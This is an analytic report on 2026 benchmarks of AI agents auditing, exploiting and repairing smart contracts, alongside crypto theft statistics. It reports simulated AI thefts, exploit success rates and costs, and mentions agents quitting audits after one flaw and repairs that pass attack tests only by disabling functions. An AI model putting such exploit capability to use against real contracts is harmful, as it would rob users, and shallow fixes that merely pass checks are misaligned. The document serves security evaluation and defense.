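In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark that covers defense as well as theft. Most of the flaws it tests agents on come from Code4rena, which runs contests for independent auditors to find flaws in a project's code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks. In the first, an agent audits the code and earns credit for each known flaw it reports. In the second, it repairs the code, and automated tests check that the attack now fails and the contract still works. In the third, it tries to take funds from contracts running on a private blockchain.

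The best agent at theft, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 71.0%. GPT-5, one of the models in Anthropic's study, scored 33.3%. Agents did worse on the other two tasks, and at launch the best of them found 45.6% of the flaws, according to Peng and colleagues. The gap between 71.0% and 45.6% is weak evidence of an advantage for attackers, because the theft task uses only about two dozen of the flaws. Better evidence is that agents sometimes stopped auditing after finding one flaw, since a thief needs only one but an auditor has to find them all.

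The launch paper listed 120 flaws and a best theft score of 72.2%, while OpenAI's page now lists 117 flaws and a score of 71.0%. The scores are consistent with OpenAI removing one theft task that the agent had solved, since 17.33 points out of 24 is 72.2% and 16.33 out of 23 is 71.0%. (Agents get partial credit for taking part of the money.) OpenAI's page gives no reason for the change, but OpenAI may have been responding to the audit firm OpenZeppelin, which had disputed four entries.

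OpenZeppelin (2026) reported in March that nobody could exploit these four flaws, although EVMbench listed them as high severity. All four were in contracts for Tempo, a payments blockchain. In one supposed flaw, a user could cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address, so the second fails. Another required a subtraction to wrap around below zero, which the contract's compiler prevents. An agent that correctly ignored these flaws would have lost points.

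OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, but anyone can check its reasoning against the code. Four entries out of 120 can change a detection score by only about three percentage points. Memorization may be a bigger problem. About 36 of the 40 projects predate August 2025, so the models may have trained on the published audit reports. OpenZeppelin reviewed only the newer audits, so the older ones may contain more errors.

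The EVMbench paper concluded that finding flaws is the main bottleneck, and that repairing or exploiting them is easier. When given the broken mechanism, GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws, and its theft score rose from 62.5% to 76.4%. If the conclusion is right, better searching would help owners as much as thieves. Peng and colleagues tested this conclusion on thefts that no model could have seen in training.

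### Why 110 attempts at theft all failed

They collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026 and gave each agent a fork of the blockchain as it stood one block before the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 (65%) of the 20 cases where its answer could count. Five agents then tried to exploit all 22 contracts, with six hours for each, but none made a profit on any of them.

The agents spent most of their time reading code and looking up balances without settling on a plan. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions, and others could not put the necessary loans, token approvals and trades in the right order. Yet in Anthropic's study, older models had exploited 19 of 34 contracts. The table compares the two tests with the exploit task in CyberChainBench, the later benchmark by Huang and colleagues.

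| Test | Thefts | What the agent received | Time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 34 | Source code, balances, exchange details, a million native tokens | Eight attempts of 60 minutes | 19 contracts robbed (three models combined) |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 | A fork and standard tools, no hints | One attempt of 6 hours | None robbed |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 | A fork, the type of flaw, the faulty function, a tool that reports profit | One session of 30 minutes | 43.7% of the real thief's profit, on average |

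Weak models can't explain why the five agents failed on all 22 contracts. One of the agents was Opus 4.6, which averaged 37.4% of the real thief's profit in CyberChainBench. Eight attempts give a better chance than one, but that difference can't explain the result either. If the five agents together had even a one-in-five chance of success on each contract, they would fail on all 22 less than 1% of the time.

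The setup probably matters more. An agent in SCONE-bench starts with a large balance and can buy the tokens an attack requires. The agents in the March test had to obtain them, often with a flash loan, and this was one of the steps where they failed. SCONE-bench also supplies the balances and exchange details that the March agents had to look up. Peng and colleagues accept that their stricter conditions explain part of the gap. They also reached the models through a reseller, OpenRouter, and could not rule out that it served altered versions. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

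A real thief also has to arrange loans and collect data, but can write the tools for this once and reuse them on every contract. SCONE-bench is therefore a better guide to what a prepared attacker could do, while the March test shows what happens when someone tries an ordinary coding agent on a contract.

The March results are moderately encouraging for defenders. In six of the 22 cases, all or nearly all the agents found the flaw, and a warning can be useful even if the agent can't write the exploit. But in four cases no agent found the flaw, and neither this test nor EVMbench penalizes false alarms. An auditing agent that reports 20 problems, of which three are real, may waste more of its users' time than it saves. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents as a first filter before human review. One of the researchers works for BlockSec, which sells such reviews, but the results support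 the advice.

### The May rerun of SCONE-bench

In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues used SCONE-bench to test models on 12 contracts that thieves had exploited in 2026, after every model's knowledge cutoff. With eight attempts at each, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 for $35 million in simulated revenue, about $15 million more than the next model. Much of the gap came from the Truebit and Makina contracts. Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit Truebit, and no other model exploited Makina.

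Exploit revenue has doubled every 0.7 months among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months (1.3 in the original study) among earlier ones. The 0.7-month pace can't last long, because within a year it would turn $35 million into about $5 trillion, roughly 50 times the $100 billion or more that OpenAI says smart contracts hold.

Cheng and colleagues write that the plateau they had expected has "evidently" not arrived. But the success rate on this list has reached 100%, so measuring much further progress will require harder targets.

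The rerun is strong evidence that agents can exploit flaws they have not read about when told which contract to attack. This favors attackers, but not immediately, because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Cheng and colleagues expected similarly capable models to become widely available within six to twelve months, between November 2026 and May 2027. Until then, defenders with access could look for flaws that most thieves' models would miss. But the next-best model's $20 million shows that a thief did not need Mythos to profit from many of these contracts.

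### Repairs in CyberChainBench

CyberChainBench, released in June, tests detection, exploitation and repair on real thefts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best headline scores in all three: 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on repair. The agent gets more help at each stage, so the three tasks are not equally hard versions of the same test. For detection, it starts with little more than the contract's address. For exploitation, it also learns the type of flaw and the faulty function, and for repair, it sees the original attack as well.

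An agent gets credit for detection only if it names both the flawed function and the type of flaw. The most common mistake was calling an accounting error "price manipulation", which gets no credit. GPT-5.5 picked the right function in 50.8% of cases. An auditor who knew which function to examine could often work out the rest, so the 37.5% detection score probably understates how useful the agent would be.

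The repair score is more discouraging, since agents did worst at repair even though they had the most information for it. A repair passes only if it stops the original attack and past legitimate transactions still work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of its repairs also preserved normal use. Most of its repairs apparently just disabled the function. That could still be useful as a crude pause switch during an attack, but it isn't a repair that would be acceptable to users.

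GPT-5.2 had repaired 90.2% of EVMbench's flaws when told what was broken, but it repaired only about a fifth of the flaws in Huang and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that EVMbench checks repairs mainly with the project's own tests, while Huang and colleagues replay transactions that real users sent. Their method is closer to what an owner of a live contract needs.

Only 94 of the 541 robbed contracts could be used to test repairs. The others lacked an upgradeable design, published source code or suitable past transactions. Better repair agents would therefore do little for most contracts already in use.

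The model fees for writing an exploit are also too low to be an obstacle. GPT-5.5 cost $2.39 per case, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, averaged 36.6% of the real thief's profit for $0.37 per case. Finding a vulnerable contract costs extra.

### More thefts, mostly small

If AI agents make it cheap to search neglected contracts, thefts should become more frequent but not necessarily larger. The records for 2026 fit this pattern. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* counts more hacks than in any earlier six-month period, but significantly lower losses. Exploits of contract code account for most of the increase in hacks but only a small share of the losses.

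The number of hacks kept rising into the summer. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* cites another security firm, PeckShield, which counted 16 hacks in January, about 40 in each of April, May and June, and a record 50 in August. Losses in August were $136 million, about half of July's.

Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* attributes 44 of the 67 incidents between April and June to contract flaws, but only $87.7 million of the $763.9 million lost, or about 11%. Losses from these flaws averaged $2 million per incident. Contract flaws had cost $263.1 million in the same quarter of 2025, so losses from the kind of attack that SCONE-bench measures fell by two-thirds while AI models improved rapidly.

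Two thefts accounted for most of the money stolen, and TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) describes both. The thieves spent months deceiving people who could approve transactions at Drift, a trading service, then took $285 million in about 12 minutes. KelpDAO lost $292 million through a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains, because the bridge needed only one verifier to approve a transfer. Hacken says a conventional code audit would have caught neither problem.

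Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) reports that Manuel Aráoz, a founder of OpenZeppelin, responded to the spring's losses in May by declaring "all of DeFi unsafe". Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly later called the fear a "false alarm" because both the monthly losses and the median theft had fallen. Qureshi's figures are good evidence against a general collapse, but they are less reassuring for people with money in small or old contracts, because thieves are now robbing more projects.

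### How much of the rise is due to AI

No public count separates thefts that involved AI from those that did not. Natalie Newson, an investigator at the security firm CertiK, told Cointelegraph that it is difficult to prove whether a thief used AI to find a flaw. Newson looks for changes in behavior instead. In the first half of 2026, 73 thefts exploited contracts that had been in use for at least a year, more than three times the rate in 2025, when there were 45 in the full year. These older contracts accounted for over a third of the 204 thefts through code flaws that CertiK recorded in those six months.

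Thieves are returning to old contracts, and this is the best evidence that AI is already helping them. These contracts have been public for years, and a fall in the cost of searching them would explain why thieves are returning now. In June, for instance, thieves robbed Aztec Connect, a retired system for processing Ethereum transactions, twice within a few days, taking about $2.2 million each time through different flaws. But better conventional tools, or thieves copying one another, could produce the same pattern.

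The evidence from unpublished code is weaker. According to Cointelegraph, the analysis firm Chainalysis identified $36.7 million stolen from services that had never published their source code. Sully Hanif of Chainalysis warns that attackers are using language models to work backward from the compiled code. That would fit what Xiao and colleagues predicted, that secret code would offer less protection as agents improved. However, about a fifth of the thefts that Huang and colleagues collected, going back to 2020, involved contracts with unpublished code. The $36.7 million supports the prediction only if such thefts have become more common.

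TRM Labs also suspects AI was used in the Drift and KelpDAO thefts. The Next Web (2026) quotes TRM investigator Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst, who considers this highly likely because the attacks were so sophisticated. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) relies on the same firm's judgment, so the two articles aren't independent evidence. Sophistication is poor evidence by itself, since a patient group with enough money could carry out such attacks without AI.

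Security companies disagree about the wider trend, and most have a commercial interest in the question. The chief executive of Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programs, has blamed AI for a "vulnerability apocalypse", according to a Cointelegraph headline. But according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*, Immunefi credits bounties, audit contests and continuous security coverage for a 74% fall in DeFi losses from 2022 to 2025. Because of those dates, the fall is little evidence of how well defenses work against the newest models. Losses also rose from $534 million in 2024 to $680.3 million in 2025.

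CertiK's chief executive, Ronghui Gu, argues in The Block's *'It's an unfair game'* (2026) that AI favors attackers, but also says attackers are turning from contract flaws to weaknesses in how companies operate. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken thinks "the hype is ahead of the incident data" but expects the data to catch up. Ajayi's assessment seems right for now. AI has probably contributed to the rise in small thefts, but the public evidence does not show that it caused the largest ones.

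### Whether AI audits have prevented losses

Gizmodo reported that the founders of Uniswap and Aave, two of the largest DeFi services, answered Aráoz by pointing out that defenders use the same tools. zkSecurity's AI-assisted audit system has found flaws in a cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare and in several other projects, though it missed some that zkSecurity found later. These results are useful, but zkSecurity does not say how much money, if any, they saved.

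The closest case to a prevented theft involves two systems with the same setup mistake. Both used zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. White-hat hackers rescued about $1.5 million from one system, while a thief took 5 Ether from the other. zkSecurity says a model can detect the mistake immediately with a very simple prompt, but it doesn't say the rescuers used one. A theft that never happens leaves no loss to count, so the shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence against AI audits.

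zkSecurity recommends repeated audits because an old one says little about what current tools can find. It sells an AI auditor that runs continuously, so it benefits from this advice, but the thefts from old contracts support it. The firm also expects that checking and handling reports will become the bottleneck, as bounty programs fill up with duplicates and worthless AI-written submissions alongside real findings.
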